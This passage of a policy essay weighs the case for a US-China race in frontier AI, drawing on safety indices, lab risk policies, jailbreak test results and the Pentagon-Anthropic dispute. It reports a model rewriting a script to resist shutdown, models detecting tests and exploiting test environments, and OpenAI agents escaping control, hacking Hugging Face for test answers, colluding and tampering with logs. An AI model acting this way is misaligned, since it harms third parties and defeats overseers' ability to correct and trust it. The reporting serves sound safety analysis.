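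In August 2026, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and publicly gave safety as its reason, which was a sign of change. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab doing this. Zhipu also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests, but the screening works only on Zhipu's own service.

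DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026, almost two years after its pledge. Before that, it was the only Chinese company to get an F for its safety framework in the index. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each danger, DeepSeek compares a new model with those that other developers have already released:

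1. If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
2. If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones, DeepSeek also has to analyse whether the model crosses certain red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from a new ethics committee.
3. If it matches the frontier, DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the committee approves and an assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety.

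DeepSeek's AI risk management policy requires separate approvals for its online service and for open weights (*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Before DeepSeek publishes a model, it will test that model without the filters that protect its online service (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). This is the right test for open weights because they come without those filters.

The policy's main weakness is that its thresholds move with the best open-weight model available. If Moonshot published a model that was dangerously good at biology, DeepSeek could then publish a slightly weaker one after only an ordinary assessment, because DeepSeek's model would no longer match the best open weights. Moonshot's own rule for hacking skills has a similar flaw. Such rules limit only the danger that each release adds, so the total can still build up over several releases.

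DeepSeek's committee also consists mainly of its own managers and staff, including people from product and operations, and invites outside experts only when necessary. American practice is not much more independent. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the index's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. 刘 points out that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with profit.

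### How well the models resist misuse

Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what a company chooses to publish. They show the clearest gap between Chinese and American developers, at least for misuse.

In 2025, the US government's CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

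Zhipu did somewhat better in 2026. When CAISI tested its GLM-5.2, the model seemed to resist jailbreaking and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. But it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and it helped agents build attacks on software.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AISI. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the testers switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, not their safeguards. K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing through any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models did so with 20 on average. A model with weak safeguards does less damage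 if it is less capable, but K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3 and also refused none of AISI's tasks.

CAISI isn't a neutral judge, but Chinese testers have found some of the same problems. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major think tank with ties to the Chinese state tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its safety benchmark to cover more frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT's tests could become a useful check on Chinese developers, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT published most of its 2025 results without naming the models.

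Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the study but had no say over its design or findings. Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro through DeepSeek's interface, with and without the company's guardrails, and compared it with the April version and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI.

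| What Concordia measured | Result for V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Fall in safety scores when attackers adapted their jailbreaks | Roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 |
| Improvement from guardrails against such attacks | 18.2 to 47.3 points |
| Rewrote a script to avoid shutdown, without guardrails | 40% of relevant cases |
| Rewrote a script to avoid shutdown, with guardrails | 12% of relevant cases |

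Concordia found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was much safer than the previous version. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Its dangerous abilities were below the frontier in every area, and it could not complete a cyberattack on a live target by itself. But many people will run V4 Pro without DeepSeek's guardrails, so the worse results without guardrails apply to them.

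The shutdown result may not hold outside testing, because V4 Pro often showed signs of detecting that it was in a test, particularly in the shutdown tests. The model also sometimes searched for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. American models have done the same, with worse consequences.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face to look for the solutions to a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face investigated the breach with the help of a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

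OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, and says that OpenAI withheld nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found matters that OpenAI had not disclosed.

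The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. The public had believed that only one or two were involved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written by one of the investigators, reports that the agents worked together for days to make the scoring system accept cheating and tried to tamper with logs.

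Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Even so, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the incident as one of two reasons he came to think the industry must slow down. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although Amodei runs OpenAI's main competitor, he treats the incident as more than OpenAI's failure and writes that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. An investigator's personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

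Anthropic has had smaller incidents of the same kind, in which agents escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on their tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent investigators investigate the causes of the worst ones. In July, UK AISI also reported cheating in its evaluations of frontier models.

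These incidents don't prove that OpenAI is less careful than DeepSeek. The leaders have the most capable agents and the most computing power to run them, so they will usually encounter new kinds of failure first. A less careful company with equally capable agents might have had a worse incident. Since many Chinese companies keep even their risk evaluations confidential, a similar incident at one of them might never become public. The index's reviewers did record one at Alibaba, where agents acted without permission, and credited the company with handling it properly.

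But the incidents do weaken the claim that good practice on paper keeps a leader's systems under control. OpenAI ranked first in the index for risk assessment and had an unusually broad set of tests. Reviewers had faulted it for using models internally before outsiders had finished testing them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal ones. Press coverage of the index appeared on 7 July, the first day of the period that METR and Redwood investigated.

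In the first section's invented example, racing cut the risk of disaster from 25% to 20%, and the hurried leader had a 15% chance of causing one. If that chance were above about 21%, racing would increase the overall risk, even though the rival, at 40%, would still be almost twice as dangerous. The Hugging Face incident should raise estimates of the real figure for the leader, though nobody can say by how much, or how much of the problem came from haste. Most people who argue for racing treat that figure as small.

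The leaders have since delayed training for the sake of safety. According to 刘, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. These delays are stronger evidence of care than any framework, because a company several weeks ahead of its nearest competitor gives up much of its lead by waiting two months.

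Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, notes that both companies face pressure from employees who reportedly fear that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. A company whose staff can object, and sometimes win, is probably safer than one whose staff stay silent. But if the employees are right, the leaders are close to building models they can't yet release safely.

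### Whether a careful leader raises others' standards

Amodei answers the charge that Anthropic makes the race worse by arguing that a careful leader makes its competitors more careful. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives his fullest account of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they come under pressure to match practices that attract staff, customers or good press. He is explicit that the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

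Amodei's main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But it is one chief executive's recollection, and he does not name the practices or the companies.

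Risk frameworks are a better example because outsiders can follow their spread. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind the following May. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025 to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). By June 2026, all five American companies in the index had one.

The order of events fits Amodei's account, but governments were pushing in the same direction. They asked for frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024, and American and European laws then began to require some of what the companies had promised. According to the index, five American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic may still deserve some credit, because lawmakers find it easier to require something that a successful company already does. The evidence isn't enough to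 separate the effect of Anthropic's example from that of the law.

Other practices have hardly spread. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy by the summer of 2026. Anthropic has also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and had begun working with them by November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry, but it is voluntary.

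Anthropic's influence on Chinese companies is harder to trace. Hiring can explain little of it, because few researchers choose between a job at Anthropic and one at DeepSeek. DeepSeek's policy, which appeared about a week after Concordia's critical evaluation, refers to red lines from the framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese researchers have drawn on international work, so ideas from American companies may have reached DeepSeek through them. Zhipu's early access for security partners resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began four months earlier. In both cases, any influence would have come from published ideas and examples, which don't require Anthropic to race.

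The critics' best evidence is that more companies now have safety frameworks, but the pledge to pause, which could have burdened them the most, has become weaker. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early policies all set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's protections were too weak. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

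One reviewer for the index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If that is right, competitors that copied Anthropic's framework can also follow it in dropping pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have established a lasting alternative.

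OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's delay count against the harshest version of this criticism. Companies that weakened their promises to stop have still stopped, at least for a while. But when a company decides case by case whether to stop, its competitors can't rely on that decision in advance, so they have less reason to wait too.

Amodei admits to a "real tension" in his strategy. A company has more influence on others when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that a company can still set an example without being first, only less powerfully. The race to the top therefore gives Anthropic a reason to be prominent but a weaker reason to be the fastest. The more the strategy succeeds, the safer rivals become and the less there is to gain from beating them.

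### Whether the difference has grown since 2023

In early 2023, no company had published a modern risk framework, and models could do so little that careless and careful developers posed similar risks. Over the next two years, the leading American companies built up testing programmes, outside evaluations and risk frameworks, while Chinese companies mostly signed pledges. The gap in safety practice was probably widest in 2025, when CAISI found that DeepSeek's best-protected model complied with nearly every malicious request.

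The evidence since then is mixed. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer edition, DeepSeek fell from a D to an F and Zhipu from a D to a D-, while Alibaba stayed at D-. Among the American leaders, only OpenAI's overall grade fell, from C+ to C. These grades suggest a widening gap, though small differences may come from the two indicators and the new reviewer that the institute added between editions. The summer edition's evidence also stops on 3 June, before Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3, Moonshot cut its training data and DeepSeek published its policy.

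Concordia AI has tracked the models themselves for longer. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes an index that combines a model's ability to cause harm with how well it resists doing so. Risk was consistently low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, while for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax it spiked early in some areas and then fell. In May 2026, Concordia reported in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed an important threshold.

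The gap in safety practice between the leaders and their rivals is wider than in 2023 but has probably narrowed since 2025. Chinese developers have improved their safeguards and begun to publish rules for releasing models, while American leaders have weakened some of their promises. A substantial gap remains in protection against misuse, and open weights widen it.

There is much less evidence that Chinese developers are worse at preventing loss of control. No developer in the index had a good plan for it, DeepSeek's model resisted shutdown in tests, and OpenAI's agents actually escaped. American developers therefore have better grounds for calling Chinese developers careless about terrorists using jailbroken models than about AI that nobody can control.

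Some of the widest differences in safety practice are between companies in the same country. In the summer index, Anthropic scored 1.78 points above Zhipu and 2.01 above xAI, whose grade had fallen from a D to an F since the winter. Even if Anthropic kept its lead over every Chinese developer, the difference between it and xAI would remain.

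## Whether an American lead would prevent the harms feared from a Chinese one

Many people who argue for racing worry less about careless Chinese companies than about what the Chinese government would do with a large advantage in AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to a June report (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

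An American lead might not prevent the harms feared from a Chinese one, even if Bessent is right that a Chinese lead would be worse.

### The case against an authoritarian lead

The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which compares two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, China is only a few months behind and has put AI to use faster.

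Anthropic argues first that AI would remove a limit on repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and arrest their citizens, and AI could take over much of that work. Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and China has exported such tools to other autocracies.

The second argument is military. Anthropic writes that the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". Better AI would also speed up research on chips and biotechnology, so a lead in AI could lead to advantages in other fields. If a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself.

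Anthropic's third argument is that the countries that build the most capable systems will shape the rules for everyone else. China could gain this influence even with slightly weaker models, if much of the world came to depend on cheap Chinese AI running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres.

The argument about repression has the best evidence, because it is based on what the Chinese government already does. It is also the most serious if AI could make a regime permanent. American voters can remove a president who misuses AI, while Chinese citizens have no such remedy now and might lose any chance of getting one.

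### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic in his newsletter, ChinAI. His post, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded, including that Chinese developers depend on distillation.

Ding begins with the timing, joking that AGI has been two years away ever since he started working on AI governance in 2017. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects transformative AI by 2028. But a forecast that slips by a year or so could still be roughly right. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI.

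Ding's best objection is that new capabilities change the balance of power slowly. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and they all took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. An army would have far more to reorganise than a three-person team at OpenAI that built software entirely with AI. Even that team had to reorganise its work, and for a time it spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's mistakes.

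One of Ding's readers replied that Ding did not take recursive self-improvement seriously enough, and that AI might improve massively and surprisingly fast. The reply has some force, but how much depends on the capability. A government with a model that finds software flaws can use it almost at once. Drone swarms need factories, trained units and supplies as well as a model, so Ding's history is a better guide to them than Anthropic's "weeks".

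Ding also doubts that China would be better at putting AI to use. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's military uses civilian technology less efficiently than America's. Anthropic could answer that Beijing's AI+ policy is meant to fix this weakness, and that China's industrial base would help it turn AI into weapons. Cloud adoption is a poor guide to China's ability to produce drones, which its factories may be well placed to make.

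Ding's other objections are more mixed:

- He rejects the choice between an American and an authoritarian future, since the two countries' technologies are entangled. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a Kimi model.
- He cites research suggesting that Chinese internet infrastructure would not increase repression by governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism. That still leaves the people who live under governments that have.
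- He concedes that the Communist Party might get first access to a Chinese Mythos, because Chinese rules require companies to report software vulnerabilities. But it is unclear which companies the rules cover.
- He is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and he points out that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder.

### What the lead would be in

Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what such a lead would consist of. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October.

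Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, which a higher place on a leaderboard does not do by itself. China would have a serious advantage, for example, if it could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. He judges an advantage by whether it works outside a benchmark, whether the other side has countermeasures, and whether it would outlast the next model release.

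Anthropic gives a partial answer by dividing the competition into four parts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic changes that AI brings. It considers intelligence the most important because a better model helps with the others. A government also can't know in advance which capability will matter, which is a reason to want a general lead. But Anthropic does not explain how many months of lead in intelligence would make up for having fewer factories.

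Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei mentions the danger that Chinese projects fail to align their AI before he considers what happens if they succeed.

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop building frontier AI while China continues. He wants the United States to stay strong enough to deter and defend, which is a much smaller aim than gaining an overwhelming lead.

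### What China is trying to achieve

Some critics believe Beijing wants to use AI throughout the economy and avoid falling behind, not to race the United States to superintelligence.

Chinese policy appears to focus mostly on applying AI. The AI+ initiative aims to bring AI into industry and government, and Beijing particularly emphasises "embodied intelligence", such as robots. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, found that AI was a major priority for the Communist Party, though not clearly its top one, and that the party was mostly interested in specific applications. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Mateusz cites a journalist who criticised the commission for giving no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

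*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI in public rhetoric, investment or the concentration of resources. It adds that governments in a real race would probably spend far more on frontier AI and would not let companies publish the weights of their best models.

China's spending also does not look like a sprint to AGI. Private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, compared with about $12 billion in China. Even with a high estimate of $56 billion in Chinese government funding added, the Chinese total is less than a quarter of the American private figure. To help its own chipmakers, Beijing has also discouraged purchases of American chips, which a government whose overriding goal was to reach AGI first would probably not do.

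In defence of racing, Anthropic points out that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese companies are trying to reach the frontier whatever the official plans emphasise. Defenders also argue that low spending may reflect export controls, which limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, and that intentions can change faster than capabilities. Much of the evidence that China isn't racing dates from 2025, and Epoch AI has since seen signs of more interest in AGI in the latest Five-Year Plan.

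The evidence better fits a Chinese government that badly wants to keep up than one racing to build superintelligence. China could still be dangerous, because the state could take over a very powerful system that DeepSeek or Moonshot had built for commercial reasons. But the evidence weakens the claim that Beijing would accept any risk to build superintelligence first, and so the claim that American restraint wouldn't change Chinese plans.

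### How large a lead would have to be

People who want to "win" can mean at least three things. One is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". Another is a lasting edge, a lead of a year or more that the leader keeps renewing. The third is a head start of a few months, like the current American lead over China.

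A decisive advantage is very hard to get. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it would take a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or sabotage a gradual gain. The leader would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the gap may matter more than reaching any particular level first. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents but still could not impose the government it wanted.

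The usual answer is that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a gap of many levels of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country has a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI, and that the faster AI improves, the less likely the country is to keep control.

Whether a lead protects anyone depends on the harm. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

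| Harm feared from China | A few months' head start | A lasting edge of a year or two | A decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression inside China | No protection | Very little | Could end it, but only by coercing a nuclear power |
| Surveillance tools sold abroad | Very little | Some, if buyers prefer American systems | Could stop it |
| AI-driven cyberattacks | Time to repair some software | Time to repair much more | Could stop them |
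| Military domination | Some protection, since China isn't ahead | Strong protection if the armed forces put it to use | Complete protection |
| China losing control of its own AI | A short delay | Time to develop and share safety methods | Could stop the project |

An American lead does least to prevent China's surveillance of its own citizens, the feared harm with the best evidence, because China can do this with year-old models. The case for racing is stronger on the military danger, but there the United States mainly needs to avoid falling far behind, which is Bauschard's aim.

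Politicians often want more than that. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* that American officials fear China pulling ahead even a little. But if a six-month lead isn't enough for the United States to dominate China, it probably wouldn't be enough for China to dominate the United States either. If it is enough, China already has reason to fear for its survival.

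Defenders can reply that the two cases aren't symmetrical. In January 2025 Amodei argued that even with equal AI, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a larger industrial base. The worry is reasonable, but it suggests that the United States needs more drones and factories at least as much as better models.

Anthropic's argument depends on a lasting American lead. It describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" and rejects the idea of a finish line. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind and democracies have no security advantage in AI. By that standard, the present American lead is too small. Anthropic proposes enlarging it by closing the gaps in export controls, stopping distillation, and promoting American AI abroad. None of these measures requires American companies to train more powerful models sooner.

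The leader also has to use the lead for something. Mateusz notes that people who argue for racing seldom explain what the United States should do once it is ahead. Amodei did so in 2024, when he proposed an "entente strategy" in which democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that joined them. Bessent offers a more modest use. According to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), he said China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. Anthropic likewise thinks safety talks would go better with a large American lead.

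A lead could also give the US more time for safety, but only if the government is willing to use some of it for caution, and so far it has been reluctant to. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

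Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should refuse to race. They grant the premises and try to show where they lead:

1. The first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, gains a decisive military advantage.
2. States know this and act rationally to survive.
3. A rival will therefore see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, and may attack or sabotage it before it succeeds.
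4. AI that could defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it.
5. Whoever controls such AI would have the same overwhelming power over people at home.
6. So even the winner would probably lose what it was racing to protect, and both sides would be better off if neither raced.

#### Provoking the rival

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid provoking a rival, and all of them have drawbacks. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing. The leader might keep its progress secret, but huge data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. Or the rival might believe it can still win, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time for safety. Good security would stop China from keeping up by stealing the leader's research, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

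An American lead could endanger Taiwan because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

A rival may not attack to prevent an American lead. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb, although some Americans proposed it, and attacking a nuclear power now would be far more dangerous. AI progress may also be too gradual to give a rival an obvious moment to strike. But gradual progress also makes a decisive advantage less likely. People who rely on gradual progress to dismiss the risk of attack can still favor racing for a lasting edge, but they can no longer claim that whoever comes first wins everything.

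#### Losing control

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. They argue that the danger is greater if superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage, because only very fast progress could leave every other army and AI system behind. Progress that fast would give researchers little time to adapt their methods to each new system.

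Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing undermines safety research. If developers replace models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each one. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails.

Supporters of racing can answer with Anthropic's 2023 argument that safety research needs powerful models. Amodei, one of the best-known defenders of building at the frontier, used to find this persuasive. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment on the models of the time was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. But he no longer thinks safety research needs more powerful models as soon as possible. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

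#### Whether both sides would rather hold back

The two papers also disagree with advocates of racing about the countries' incentives. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of superintelligence make the race a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

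The table compares the payoffs to one country in each version. The numbers are only illustrations, and the bottom row follows from them.

| Outcome for one country | Advocates of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe them | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
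| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| When holding back pays | Never | Never better, and equal only if the rival is certain to hold back | If the rival is more than 11% likely to hold back |

The 11% comes from comparing expected payoffs. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore worth more when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 2.5 instead of 10, *p* would have to be above two in three.

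Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs do not fully support their conclusion. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these payoffs it is never worse than holding back and is better whenever the rival races. They also say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that a catastrophe such as human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory, which would change the order. Their case depends mainly, however, on the claim that a country can influence its rival. If the United States races, China has more reason to race, which makes the prediction that China would race anyway self-fulfilling.

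This also shows the limits of their argument, because they take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless. Katzke and Futerman give an example with a similar result. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. That changes if the chance of losing control rises above 20%, or if an agreement makes China less likely to build.

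In a passage that Mateusz quotes, critics of Amodei's entente strategy call the contest a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes. That is true if nobody can control the AI that the winner builds. But someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is much more likely than loss of control can accept this and still prefer to race.

The case against racing is strongest when the goal is a decisive advantage, because the power that would make such an advantage worth having also makes it dangerous to pursue. The case is weaker against Anthropic's goal of a lasting edge, which would threaten China less and leave more time for safety. But Beijing might not be able to tell the two goals apart, because a 24-month American lead while AI is improving itself could look much like an attempt at domination.

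### The American government as the better hands

The danger of concentrated power in the United States depends on the government that would hold it. In early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had little reason to ask what an American administration would do to an AI company that refused its demands. In 2026, Anthropic refused an administration's demands, and the administration acted against it.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court opinion:

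- In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk.
- On 6 March, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

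Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The Pentagon's case is stronger than the label suggests. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, since voters did not elect Amodei and Anthropic itself wrote in May that responsibility for the most advanced AI should rest with elected governments.

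Anthropic replied that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also objected to being punished with a label meant for security threats when the Pentagon could have bought AI from someone else. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that other businesses now risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

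The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of Hegseth's two designations (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found that it was "illegal and baseless" and amounted to unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the wider bans. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law, and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

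The two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, closely resemble what it fears from China. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so the dispute doesn't prove that it planned to spy on Americans. But the law may not cover what AI makes possible, and the administration was willing to seriously harm a company for keeping a stricter rule.

The dispute also shows how the two countries still differ. Anthropic publicly refused the Defense Secretary, sued the government and won part of its case. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek defying the Chinese military in this way. In November, American voters gave the opposition control of both houses of Congress. Anthropic evidently still sees a difference, since it published its case for an American lead two months after the Pentagon blacklisted it.

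There is less reason than in 2023 to trust an American president to use powerful AI with restraint, but still good reason to prefer American institutions to Chinese ones. This is a much better argument for a limited American lead than for a decisive one. Courts, elections and companies that refuse to cooperate can restrain a government with somewhat better AI than its rivals, but they might not be able to restrain one whose AI could overpower every army in the world, including its own.

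## Whether law and agreements have become an alternative to racing

Most people who defend racing to build frontier AI accept that it is dangerous, but they say the risk is worth taking because nothing safer would keep AI out of worse hands. That was hard to dispute in early 2023, because no country had a law written for frontier AI and the American and Chinese governments had never held official talks about it. There have since been both laws and talks, but few of the new rules apply to the rivals that the argument is about.

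### When necessity excuses a dangerous act

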